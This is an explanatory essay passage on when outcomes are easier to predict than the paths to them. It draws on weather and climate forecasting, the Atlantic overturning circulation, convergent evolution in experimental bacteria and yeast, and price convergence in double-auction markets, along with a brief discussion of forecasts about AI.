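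The biggest difference between molecules and people is that people choose their moves. In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later known as Maxwell's demon, who watches the molecules of a gas and works a small door between two chambers. By letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, the demon makes one side hotter and the other colder, a state that almost none of the gas's possible arrangements share. Physicists now generally hold that this does not violate the second law, because the demon must produce at least as much entropy elsewhere, in handling the information it gathers, as it removes from the gas.

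Suppose 100 molecules in the Ehrenfest urn start evenly split between two boxes, and a demon blocks every move out of box A. On average, all of them will be in A after about 450 picks. Without the demon, that happens about once in 10³⁰ picks. In a contest, both sides act like demons, each looking for rare moves that lead to the outcome it wants and trying to block the other's.

### A strong optimiser as a source of predictability

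Defenders of easy calls can accept all this and reply that a capable agent makes the outcome more predictable because it chooses its moves. Anyone who knows that the demon wants the molecules in A, and that it can work the door, will predict that they end up in A. The If Anyone Builds It page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the chess program Stockfish to argue that the smarter an AI is, the harder its exact actions are to predict, but the easier it is to predict that it will reach whatever outcome it is steering towards.

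The reply is a good one, but accepting it means giving up the argument from counting. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* points out that increasing entropy moves a system towards a wide set of states, whereas optimisation moves it towards a narrow one. We need to know that nothing is steering the molecules to predict that the ice will melt, but to predict where an optimiser will end up, we need to know its aim and whether it can overcome whatever stands in the way.

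Another commenter there gives the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. We can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are inside. Suppose the house loses 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air, and the heater can supply 4,000 watts. The heater can then keep the room at 20°C as long as the outside temperature stays above freezing. If it stays at −10°C outside, the room will only reach 10°C, however high the setting. If we knew that the heater was powerful but couldn't see the dial, we could predict that the temperature would hold steady without knowing what it would be.

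## Climate and weather

In January, anyone in Europe can predict that July will be warmer, but nobody can predict which days in July will be wet. Similarly, climate scientists project the average temperature at the end of the century, though they can't predict the weather on any particular day in 2100. An average can therefore be easier to predict than the daily weather that makes it up, but this doesn't mean that the distant future is easier to predict than the near future.

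### The limit on weather forecasts

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring it grow. In *Climatic Predictability*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) reports that these errors doubled every two to four days in the global models of the time. The growth slows as the errors get larger and stops once the forecast is no better than a realistic state of the atmosphere picked at random.

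Lorenz concluded that the smallest motions of the air put an absolute limit of "a few weeks" on day-to-day forecasts. Errors in these motions reach full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so they cause errors of about one degree and one metre per second in the larger motions, even if the forecaster had measured those perfectly. These errors then double every three days. If steady doubling were the only way errors grew, each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy would extend the forecast by another ten days, without limit.

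Such a limit can arise when errors spread faster at smaller scales. Suppose errors in the largest weather systems take five days to ruin a forecast, and errors at each smaller scale take half as long to spread to the scale above. Measuring one scale finer then extends the forecast by 2.5 days, the next scale adds 1.25 days, and so on, so the total never reaches ten days however finely we measure. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos, in which errors grow at a steady rate.

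*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, and lists later estimates, most of them somewhat longer. Cutting today's errors in starting data to a tenth would give useful forecasts to about 15 days outside the tropics. Simulations with almost perfect starting data reached 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. Averaging many forecasts with slightly different starting data extended some skill to about 23 days.

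### Forecasts by machine learning

Since about 2022, neural networks trained on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather have caught up with models based on physical equations. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the networks now rival those models up to about two weeks ahead, and up to about a month when the forecasts are probabilities. A single forecast loses its value sooner. It is usually considered useful as long as the predicted departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual ones. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangu-Weather, one of the best-known networks, meets this standard for 9.3 days when it works in daily steps.

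Vonich and Hakim think the true limit may be much further away. They took another network, GraphCast, and adjusted its starting data for 732 starting times in 2020 until its forecasts matched what the atmosphere had done. The adjustments were no bigger than typical measurement errors, but on average they cut the forecast error at ten days by 86%. When they fitted a smaller set to 32 days of weather, the forecasts passed the 0.6 test for 27.5 days.

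No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments require knowing the later weather. Some also compensate for GraphCast's faults. The adjustments reduced GraphCast's error at four days by 62%, but when Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting data to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by only 21%. Forecasts fitted to the first 14 days stayed more accurate than unadjusted ones until about day 30. But the fitting gives a forecast information about the weather on day 14, so its later success resembles that of an ordinary forecast made on that day.

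Hassanzadeh and colleagues have an explanation for the networks' accuracy that doesn't require a more predictable atmosphere. They trained networks on a simplified system that Lorenz devised, in which eight slow, large-scale variables interact with 256 fast, small-scale ones. Networks that saw everything at every time step made errors about seven times larger in forecasting the slow variables than networks that saw only the slow variables at wider intervals. The second group had learned the average effect of the small motions without having to track them. Pangu-Weather behaved similarly, with the version that works in hourly steps passing the 0.6 test for only 2.0 days. (It also has to take 24 times as many steps, each of which can add an error.)

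A coarse description can improve the forecasting method as well as make the outcome easier to predict. However, the networks trained on coarse data lacked the real butterfly effect, because the motions that cause it were missing from that data. This weakens the case that weather can be predicted more than 30 days ahead, since errors may grow more slowly in GraphCast than in the atmosphere.

### Two kinds of prediction

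Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first kind follows the system forward from its present state, for example to predict whether next winter will be colder than normal. The second kind estimates how the statistics of the weather would differ under other conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. Lorenz pointed out that a prediction of the second kind isn't a forecast of the first kind unless someone also predicts that the carbon dioxide will double. Scientists now usually say that the first kind depends on initial conditions and the second on boundary conditions, and they count weather forecasts as the first kind.

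The second kind is possible because the planet's heat has to balance. Doubling carbon dioxide initially reduces the heat escaping to space by nearly 4 watts per square metre. Each degree of warming then lets roughly 1.3 more watts per square metre escape, once we allow for effects such as melting ice and changing clouds. The balance therefore returns after about 3 degrees of warming, in the same way that the leaking water tank settled. Storms move heat around the planet, but when and where they happen has little effect on the long-run balance. Scientists are less sure how clouds will change, which is a large part of why the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees.

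This reasoning assumes that each set of conditions leads to only one climate. Lorenz called such a system transitive. An intransitive system has two or more possible climates, and which one lasts may depend on chance. Lorenz didn't know which type the Earth's climate system was. He also described a system that keeps one set of statistics for a very long time and then switches to another, and mentioned a conjecture that ice ages and the warmer periods between them work like this.

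Running a good weather model for longer isn't enough to produce a climate projection. Beucler and colleagues argue that neural networks probably can't learn the effects of greenhouse gases from observations alone, because those observations don't include many of the conditions that matter. Even in weather forecasting, neural networks can do worse than physical models on record-breaking extremes. Projections for 2100 have to rely on an understanding of the mechanism, because there is no close match in the past.

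### Uncertainty by date

In *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (2009), Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton divided the uncertainty in projections into three parts. Internal variability is the climate's own fluctuation, model uncertainty comes from differences between models given the same emissions, and scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing what people will emit. Treating the parts as independent, they added the variances:

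total = internal + model + scenario

In projections of global temperature averaged over a decade, internal variability is an important source of uncertainty mainly in the first decade or so. Differences between models are then the largest source for several decades, and by the end of the century the emissions scenario matters most. In a small region such as the British Isles, internal variability stays important for longer.

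We can do a rough version of this calculation with the IPCC's 2021 projections. The table gives warming in degrees above the 1850–1900 average, with 90% ranges in brackets. For the last column, we treat the five main scenarios as equally likely, which is a simplification. The rest of the variance comes from model differences and internal variability.

| Period | Lowest emissions | Middle scenario | Highest emissions | Share of variance due to scenario |
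| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021–2040 | 1.5 (1.2–1.7) | 1.5 (1.2–1.8) | 1.6 (1.3–1.9) | 5% |
| 2041–2060 | 1.6 (1.2–2.0) | 2.0 (1.6–2.5) | 2.4 (1.9–3.0) | 51% |
| 2081–2100 | 1.4 (1.0–1.8) | 2.7 (2.1–3.5) | 4.4 (3.3–5.7) | 84% |

Many researchers now consider the highest scenario unlikely, but leaving it out reduces the last figure only to 82%. Uncertainty also grows within a single scenario. In the middle one, the range widens from 0.6 degrees in the first period to 1.4 in the last. By either measure, temperatures late in the century are harder to predict than those in the next two decades.

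Flavio Lehner and colleagues revisited the division in 2020, using seven models that had each been run many times from slightly different starting conditions, which let them measure internal variability directly. They found that the original method could be off by up to 20% for global averages and up to 50% for some regions.

Some climate outcomes are easier to predict further ahead. The world has been warming by roughly 0.2 degrees per decade, and individual years scatter around the trend by about 0.1 degrees. If years scatter independently, the chance that next year will be warmer than this one is only about 56%. The chance that the year three decades from now will be warmer than this one is above 99.99%, provided the trend continues, because the warming accumulates while the scatter stays about the same size. Hawkins and Sutton found that uncertainty about global temperature, as a fraction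 of the expected warming, was smallest a few decades ahead.

Climate scientists can predict an average, but that average depends on human choices. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. After the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate, 14 were consistent.

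### A dispute about endpoints

In 2024, MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published its communications strategy on an online forum, where commenters discussed whether its forecasts about AI could be tested. Matthew Barnett objected to Yudkowsky's view that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points, because it "would seem to reverse the usual pattern in forecasting". Another commenter replied that it is perfectly standard for endpoints to be easier to predict, since we can reasonably predict the climate in 2100 but not the weather two months ahead. The commenter later summarized the principle as "outcomes are more predictable than trajectories".

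Barnett answered that the comparison between weather and climate contrasts single values with averages. In his view, Yudkowsky's claim was more like saying that the climate in 2100 is easier to predict than the climate in 2040. The IPCC's figures support Barnett on this.

Someone else in the MIRI discussion pointed out that people who forecast the climate in 2100 almost always have forecasts for 2040 and 2070 too. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where it will be before then, though perhaps not what colour it is. A correct theory of a late state usually answers some questions about earlier times, though not necessarily all of them, and other people can use those answers to test it. This is a good argument for climate, where models calculate 2100 by stepping through the years in between. It is weaker for an event whose date is unknown, because the forecaster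 may be able to give only a probability for each earlier date.

Two other commenters objected to the premise. One said that a forecast for 2100 needs detailed assumptions about the years before it, such as annual carbon emissions. The other strongly doubted that we can predict the climate in 2100, because fusion power, geoengineering or AI might change it. Both objections apply to a forecast of what will happen, but not to a projection that assumes a stated level of emissions.

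### The Atlantic current

The commenter who had defended the principle then offered a counterexample to Barnett. The Gulf Stream, they wrote, is projected to collapse between now and 2095, with a median date of 2050. It therefore has about a 60% chance of still existing in 2040, but a more than 95% chance of being gone by 2100. Those figures give 0.97 bits of uncertainty about its state in 2040 and less than 0.3 bits about its state in 2100.

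Another reader objected that the Gulf Stream can't collapse as long as the Earth spins, and the commenter agreed that they had meant the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC). The two currents overlap, but according to the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2023), winds drive most of the Gulf Stream, while differences in seawater density drive the AMOC, which carries most of the heat that reaches the northern Atlantic.

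The commenter's reasoning is valid, but the figures don't support the example. They match a 2023 estimate by Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen, which Slashdot's *Gulf Stream Could Collapse as Early as 2025, Study Suggests* reports as a collapse between 2025 and 2095 if the world doesn't cut emissions. The Ditlevsens fitted past sea temperatures to a model of a system heading steadily towards a tipping point, the threshold beyond which a shutdown becomes inevitable. Their range is therefore an estimate of when the collapse would come if that model is right, not a 95% probability that it will come. An IPCC special report, which RealClimate (2023) quotes, had judged a collapse this century very unlikely, meaning a probability below 10%, though with only medium confidence.

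Scientists have since become more worried. Researchers who extended climate simulations to 2300 and 2500 concluded that the risk of a shutdown was more serious than many people realised, according to Slashdot's *Collapse of critical Atlantic current is no longer low likelihood, study finds*. In 2026, a team that used ocean observations to pick out the most reliable models estimated that the AMOC will be 42% to 58% slower in 2100. A news report quoted by the forum user lowspeedchase (2026) describes a slowdown of this size as almost certain to end in collapse. The report also quotes the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, who now puts the chance of a shutdown at more than 50%. In *Critical Atlantic current significantly more likely to collapse than thought* (2026), he says he fears the current could pass its tipping point around mid-century.

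Even if these warnings are right, the AMOC isn't a case where the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it. A current can pass its tipping point decades before it stops, and one that is 42% to 58% slower in 2100 is still flowing. Someone who accepted the 2026 estimate would be fairly sure that the AMOC will be running in 2040 and less sure about 2100. When an event can't be undone, uncertainty about whether it will have happened by a given date rises until its probability reaches 50%, and then falls. The AMOC's state in 2100 would be easier to predict than its state in 2040 only if a complete shutdown by 2100 were close to certain, and current science doesn't support that.

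## Convergent evolution

Climate scientists can run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, but life on Earth has evolved only once. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape, erasing everything after some point, and letting it run again. He predicted that any replay would go down "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in Blount 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*).

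Gould's evidence came from the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils about 500 million years old, whose animals had a wider range of body plans than all the animals alive today. Only a few of those body plans survived. According to *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015), Gould saw no obvious superiority in the survivors and compared mass extinctions to lotteries. If a small animal called *Pikaia* had died out, there would have been no vertebrates.

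Simon Conway Morris, who had helped to reinterpret the same fossils, came to the opposite view. He wrote in 2003 that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". His main evidence is convergent evolution, in which lineages independently evolve similar traits. Vertebrates and octopuses, for example, both have camera eyes, with a single lens that focuses an image, but their common ancestor did not. Orgogozo reports that at least 49 animal lineages have independently evolved organs for detecting light. These organs come in six types, from simple eyespots to camera eyes, and each type has evolved at least five times. Australia has 13 marsupial counterparts of placental mammals elsewhere, such as the wolf, the anteater and the flying squirrel. In *Evolution* (2010), Conway Morris repeats his view that something very like a human was inevitable.

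Part of this disagreement is about how to describe the outcome. A replay could produce a world with no vertebrates but with camera eyes, in animals like octopuses. Gould could call that world radically different, while Conway Morris could say that camera eyes had evolved again. But they also disagree about whether anything like a human would evolve, and the repeated evolution of eyes doesn't settle that.

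### What a list of examples leaves out

A list of convergences includes only the cases where something repeated. We know of 49 lineages that evolved light detectors, but the list leaves out the lineages that lived in the light and never did, so we can't turn it into a probability. Orgogozo also points out that biologists usually pick examples of convergence first and look for a shared environment afterwards. Many animals in snowy places are white, for instance, and camouflage seems to explain it. But the snow flea, a springtail 1.5 millimetres long that lives on snow, is dark, so a prediction of its colour based on its environment would have been wrong.

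Some important evolutionary steps, such as the origin of mitochondria, seem to have happened only once. Mitochondria supply our cells with energy and descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells. Conway Morris suggests that there may have been several such origins whose descendants became too similar to tell apart, but he accepts that current evidence points to one. A single occurrence is hard to interpret because the step may have been very unlikely, or it may have been bound to happen and the first lineage to take it left no room for others.

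Shared ancestry is another problem. All known species have a common origin, so no two examples of convergence are completely independent. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved their eyes separately, but both inherited light-sensitive proteins from the same ancestor. Pea aphids, gall midges and spider mites each acquired genes from fungi that let them make orange pigments. Orgogozo notes that the genes worked because all three already made the raw materials. In terms of basins of attraction, these lineages started close together, so their convergence doesn't show that a very different form of life would reach the same outcome.

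### Twelve populations of bacteria

Experiments can avoid some of these problems, because the experimenters choose the starting point and count every run. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor, each in its own flask with a little glucose. Every day, his team transfers 1% of each culture to fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the team freezes a sample that can be revived later.

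The researchers measure fitness by growing evolved bacteria in the same flask as a reference strain and dividing one growth rate by the other. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski showed that fitness had risen along similar curves in the different populations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the formula for the average as

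w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. By this formula, the bacteria were 37% fitter than their ancestor after 5,000 generations, 55% fitter after 20,000 and 70% fitter after 50,000. A rival formula, in which fitness levels off, also fitted the data fairly well. But when the researchers fitted both to the early generations only, the formula without a ceiling predicted the later ones accurately and the rival predicted too little improvement.

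Lenski and colleagues then tested both formulas on new measurements from more than 1,100 competitions between strains. From generation 40,000 to 60,000, the formula without a ceiling predicted a gain of 3.9%, and the one with a ceiling predicted 1.3%. The actual average was 5.1%, and individual populations ranged from 2.5% to 7.6%. The formulas were based on data up to generation 50,000, so only the last 10,000 generations were a true forecast. For that period, the formulas predicted gains of 1.7% and 0.5% respectively, and the actual average was 2.7%. The formula without a ceiling was closer, and it got the direction and rough size of the change right, but its predictions were somewhat too low.

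This test covered only nine of the twelve populations. The researchers excluded the other three because the usual method of measuring fitness no longer worked on them. One of those three had done something that no fitness curve could have predicted.

### Growth on citrate

The liquid in the flasks also contains plenty of citrate. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this to help identify the species. Shortly before generation 31,500, a few cells in one population gained the ability. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, traced it to a duplicated stretch of DNA. The bacteria already had a gene for taking up citrate, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. The duplication put a copy of the gene next to a switch that is active in those conditions.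 At first the cells grew very poorly on citrate. After further mutations they became most of the population, which grew several times larger. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that after 30 years none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability.

In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested two explanations. The mutation might be extremely rare but possible in any population at any time, or earlier mutations in this population might have made it possible. They revived frozen bacteria from different dates and let them evolve again. If the first explanation were right, early and late samples should have been equally likely to produce the mutation.

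Later samples were more likely to produce citrate users. Across the replays, which started from 270 clones (each grown from a single cell), citrate users appeared 17 times. They came from 13 of the clones, all from generation 20,000 or later. Blount found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. The change was very rare even in the late samples.

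By generation 20,000 the population had divided into three branches that lived side by side. Later sequencing showed that 8 of the 37 clones tested from the branch where citrate use had originally evolved could evolve it again, compared with 4 of 152 from the other two. Blount and colleagues infer that at least two earlier mutations helped, one before the branches separated and another within the successful branch. When they inserted many copies of the new gene arrangement into bacteria with different histories, all could grow on citrate, but the ancestor and members of the other two branches grew poorly.

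*Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* explains that Gould used "contingency" to mean both that unpredictable events can send identical populations in different directions and that later events depend on earlier ones. The twelve flasks support the first claim, and the replays from the freezer support the second.

Conway Morris accepts that chance decided which population gained the ability but thinks this has "only parochial relevance". He says most other microorganisms can use citrate, and *E. coli* in the wild sometimes can too, because of plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria pass to each other. This is a fair reply if the question is whether some microbe somewhere will feed on a plentiful source of energy, but it wouldn't have helped anyone predict what would happen in a particular flask, where there were no plasmids to acquire. Orgogozo suggests that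 the other eleven populations might also evolve the ability given more time. If so, we could predict that citrate use would evolve eventually, but not when. One success in twelve isn't enough to tell whether this is right.

### The same result from different mutations

Tenaillon, Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues (2012), in *The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence*, ran a shorter experiment with many more populations. They kept 115 populations of *E. coli* at 42.2°C, several degrees hotter than the ancestor was used to, for 2,000 generations. They sequenced one genome from each population and found 1,331 mutations in total. Every population had become better at surviving and reproducing in the heat, but few had the same mutations.

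*The Article* (2012), a blog summary of the experiment, gives the average overlap between two populations at several levels of description, including operons (groups of neighbouring genes that the cell switches on together) and functional units (sets of genes that do related work).

| What we compare | Average overlap between two populations |
| --- | --- |
| Exact mutation | 2.6% |
| Gene | 20% |
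| Operon | 24.5% |
| Functional unit | 31.5% |
| Whether it became fitter in the heat | 100% |

Coarser descriptions also make accidental matches more likely, so we have to compare these figures with chance. *E. coli* has a little over 4,000 genes, and each population had about 12 mutations. If mutations hit genes at random, two populations would share only about 0.3% of their mutated genes, so an overlap of 20% is strong evidence of repetition. The overlap in functional units is weaker evidence because the researchers defined only ten units, using genes that had mutated more than five times, and a fair amount of overlap among ten groups would occur by chance.

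Lenski's populations show a similar pattern. Miller and colleagues (2016) cite an analysis of the first 20,000 generations in which two populations shared about 2% of their changes when compared by single DNA letter, but far more when compared by gene or operon.

In 2014, Sergey Kryazhimskiy and colleagues reported a yeast experiment that separated the two levels even more clearly. They started with 64 closely related strains and let many populations of each evolve. The strains that were fittest at the start improved the least, so the researchers could predict fitness from the starting point. But when they sequenced 104 of the evolved clones, they couldn't predict the mutations from the strain. *Meeting Report on Experimental Approaches to Evolution and Ecology* describes the mutations as random draws from a pool that all the strains shared.

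### Diminishing returns

Kryazhimskiy's team attributed the convergence to helpful mutations having less effect in organisms that are already fit. Populations that are behind therefore improve faster than those ahead. If a mutation added the same amount of fitness however fit the organism already was, lucky populations would keep their lead, and differences in luck would accumulate as in a series of coin tosses.

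The formula for Lenski's bacteria shows how strong this effect could be. Fitness rises at a rate proportional to w^(−9.5), where w is fitness relative to the ancestor, so a population 50% fitter than the ancestor improves nearly 50 times more slowly than the ancestor did. If one population begins 10% fitter than another and both follow this rule, the less fit population reaches the other's starting fitness in only about 335 generations. After 10,000 generations, their fitness differs by 0.3%, whichever mutations each acquired.

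A fitness curve could also slow without diminishing returns from mutations. A population might use up its most valuable mutations first and then have only minor ones left, even if the value of each mutation never changed. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014), an analysis of 50,000 generations of Lenski's experiment, found that the shape of the fitness curve alone does little to distinguish between these two explanations.

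Better evidence comes from putting the same mutations into different organisms. *Environment-independent distribution of mutational effects emerges from microscopic epistasis* (Ardell, Martsul and colleagues, 2024) tested about 100 mutations in 42 strains of yeast. The mutations' effects depended on the strain's fitness in nearly the same way in all six environments tested. *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness* (Persson, Stenberg and colleagues, 2022) tracked more than 18,000 yeast populations from a collection of strains that each lack one gene. Starting fitness and diminishing returns together predicted the populations' adaptation almost perfectly.

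In *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, Reddy and Desai (2021) argue that we should expect this pattern whenever fitness depends on many interacting genes. Roughly, a fit organism already has many combinations of genes that work well together, and a new mutation is likely to disturb some of them.

Orgogozo compares the predictability of evolution to that of a gas. The comparison fits the levels of description, but the mechanism is closer to that of the leaking water tank, because fitness converges when populations that are ahead slow down. These diminishing returns apply only while the organisms keep living off the same resources. The bacteria that evolved the ability to use citrate had a new source of food, and their earlier gains on glucose did not predict how large the population would become.

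### Sticklebacks

Outside the laboratory, one of the best-studied cases is the three-spined stickleback, a small fish. Marine sticklebacks have a pelvis with spines, and many populations that moved into lakes have lost most of it. Orgogozo describes a survey of 13 such populations from widely separated places. Nine were missing a piece of DNA near a gene called *Pitx1*. The missing pieces had different ends, so they were separate mutations, but all nine affected the same stretch of 488 DNA letters, which turns the gene on in the growing pelvis. The other four populations had lost the pelvis without losing that stretch.

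Nine out of 13 is a high rate of repetition, but it doesn't measure how often a stickleback population in a lake will lose its pelvis, because the researchers chose populations that had already lost it. The survey helps a forecaster who knows the trait guess the gene. To predict the trait itself, we would also have to count the lakes where the fish kept their pelvis.

Sticklebacks have also repeatedly lost their armour plates after colonising streams with few predators, and *Towards a unified framework to study causality in Earth–life systems* reports that mutations in the same genes were responsible. But many of these populations inherited the same old version of the main gene, which sea-dwelling sticklebacks still carry at low frequency. Selection repeatedly favoured this version, so these populations didn't each need a new mutation to lose their plates.

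### Forecasts made in advance

People recognised most of these cases of convergence afterwards, but a forecaster has to name the outcome in advance. The palaeontologist George McGhee has done this for Europa, a moon of Jupiter with an ocean under its ice. He predicts that any large, fast-swimming organisms there will have streamlined bodies like those of porpoises and sharks. He is probably right, because the physics of moving through water is the same there. Most of the uncertainty is about whether such organisms exist.

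Insecticide resistance in mosquitoes better shows how a biologist might forecast from a mechanism. A single change in one protein makes mosquitoes highly resistant to a common class of insecticides. Genes spell each building block of a protein with three DNA letters, and most building blocks have more than one spelling. The starting spelling at the crucial place makes no difference to a mosquito's protein, but in some species it is one letter away from the resistant form and in others it is two. Orgogozo reports that this type of resistance had appeared in five species and not in 12 others, and that the five were the ones that needed only one letter change.

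Influenza provides a regular test of evolutionary forecasting because health authorities have to choose vaccine strains months before the flu season. *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy* (2025) evaluates forecasts of H3N2, one of the main seasonal types, up to 12 months ahead. The forecasters estimate how fit each current variant is and predict how common it will be. They measure error as the average number of differences between the proteins they predicted and those that circulated. Their forecasts were more accurate over shorter periods and when laboratories shared genetic sequences sooner.

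*Forecasting protein evolution by integrating birth-death population models* (2025) describes a method for predicting how the proteins of viruses will change. The method predicted the proteins' future stability with acceptable errors, but its errors were larger for their exact sequences. These forecasts show the same difference between levels of description as the heat experiment.

Researchers have also begun to predict effects that selection wasn't acting on. *Does adaption require a complex symphony* (Udekwu and Marx, 2026) discusses a study of yeast that had adapted to one environment and then had to grow in others. Their growth in the other environments was fairly predictable, apparently because the mutations affected only a few traits that matter for growth. If this holds for other organisms, biologists could predict a good deal without knowing what each mutation does. But a laboratory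 study of yeast is only limited evidence about how predictable Gould's replay of 500 million years would be.

### What made outcomes repeat

Population size determines how many mutations arise. Each of Lenski's flasks holds roughly 500 million bacteria at the end of the day, and a given DNA letter changes about once in every ten billion copies, so that letter will change somewhere in the flask about once every 20 days. Within a few years, every population will have had many chances at every improvement that takes a single change. An improvement that needs several changes in the right order is much less likely to appear in every population, particularly if the first changes bring no benefit by themselves.

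A useful mutation can also be lost by chance while only a few cells carry it, though a larger advantage makes this less likely. By a standard approximation, a new mutation with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of surviving this stage, while one with a 10% advantage has about an 18% chance. Blount and colleagues built a strain with the first, weak form of citrate use, and its advantage over its parent was only 1%.

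Outcomes are also easier to predict when there are few good solutions. In an experiment Orgogozo describes, eight populations of yeast had to grow with very little sulphate. After about 200 generations, all were at least 50% fitter. Of the 16 clones that the researchers sequenced, 15 had extra copies of the same gene, which makes a protein that brings sulphate into the cell, and the other had changes within that gene. Lobkovsky and Koonin (2012), in *Replaying the Tape of Life*, compare *E. coli* populations that evolved resistance to different antibiotics. Resistance to trimethoprim came only from mutations in one gene and the DNA that controls it, and the mutations appeared in nearly the same order each time. For two other antibiotics, about a dozen genes were involved and the exact mutations repeated only weakly.

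Even when few solutions exist, chance early mutations can affect which one evolves. Bacteria exposed to the antibiotic cefotaxime usually become highly resistant through three mutations in a fixed order. But a few populations begin with a different mutation that stops those three from helping, and they end up less resistant.

A trait is easier to predict when many different mutations can produce it. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can evolve a wrinkled form that grows as a mat on the surface of the liquid. In 26 replicate experiments, this form always evolved through mutations in one of three genetic pathways. When the researchers disabled all three, it evolved through 13 others. Someone who had seen only the first set of experiments could have predicted that the mat would form in the second, but not which pathways would produce it.

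## Prices in competitive markets

Economists can sometimes predict the price a market will settle at, and how many goods will change hands, without knowing who will trade with whom. They need to know only the most each buyer would pay and the least each seller would accept.

Suppose five buyers each want one unit of a good and would pay at most $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2. Five sellers each have one unit and would accept no less than $9, $7, $5, $3 and $1. These numbers come from *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009). We can count how many people would trade at each price.

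| Price | Willing buyers | Willing sellers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3.50 | 4 | 2 |
| $4.50 | 3 | 2 |
| $5.50 | 3 | 3 |
| $6.50 | 2 | 3 |
| $7.50 | 2 | 4 |

Demand is the number of units buyers want at a given price, and supply is the number sellers offer. They match at any price from $5 to $6, with three buyers and three sellers. Below $5 some buyers go without and have a reason to offer more, and above $6 some sellers have a reason to accept less. The equilibrium price is therefore between $5 and $6, and the equilibrium quantity is three units.

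The three buyers value their units at $24 in total, and the three sellers would have accepted a total of $9 for theirs, so trade creates a gain of $15. No other set of trades creates more. The gain doesn't depend on the prices, because every dollar a buyer pays goes to a seller. It also doesn't depend on which of these buyers trades with which seller, or in what order. All 36 possible arrangements produce $15.

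But other trades are possible too. If the $10 buyer meets the $9 seller, the $8 buyer meets the $7 seller, and so on, all five pairs can trade without anyone losing money, and the total gain is only $5. Supply and demand limit what can happen, but they don't guarantee that traders will find the equilibrium.

### The double auction

The economist Vernon Smith began testing this in his classes in 1955. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) reports the experiments. Each student received a card with a number on it. A buyer's number was the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and a seller's was the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card.

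Smith used a double auction, in which any buyer could raise a hand and shout a bid, any seller could shout an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept. Two traders who made a deal then dropped out until the next trading period, which began five to ten minutes after the last one and used the same cards. In an earlier experiment by Edward Chamberlin, traders walked around the room bargaining in pairs, and prices varied widely.

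In Smith's first test, the numbers on the cards ran from $0.75 to $3.25, and the predicted result was six trades at $2.00. The average price was $1.80 in the first period and $2.03 in the fifth, while the typical distance of a price from $2.00 fell from about 24 cents to 7 cents. Prices tended strongly to approach the predicted level in eight of the ten experiments, though the students knew only their own numbers and what they had heard in the room.

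Theorists took much longer to explain the convergence seen in laboratories. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) describes its result as the first theoretical explanation. It proves, under fairly general conditions, that if a repeated double auction keeps returning close to some set of prices and holdings, that set is an equilibrium. The proof doesn't show that prices settle at one equilibrium, and it assumes that traders quote the most they would pay or the least they would accept, though people often don't.

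### Traders who bid at random

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much of Smith's result depended on the traders' intelligence. They replaced the people with two kinds of computer programs, both of which picked prices at random and learned nothing. The constrained programs never bid more than a unit was worth to them or sold one for less than it cost. The unconstrained programs could pick any price within a fixed range, even at a loss.

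Averaged over five markets, human traders captured about 98% of the possible gains, the constrained programs about 99%, and the unconstrained programs about 78%.

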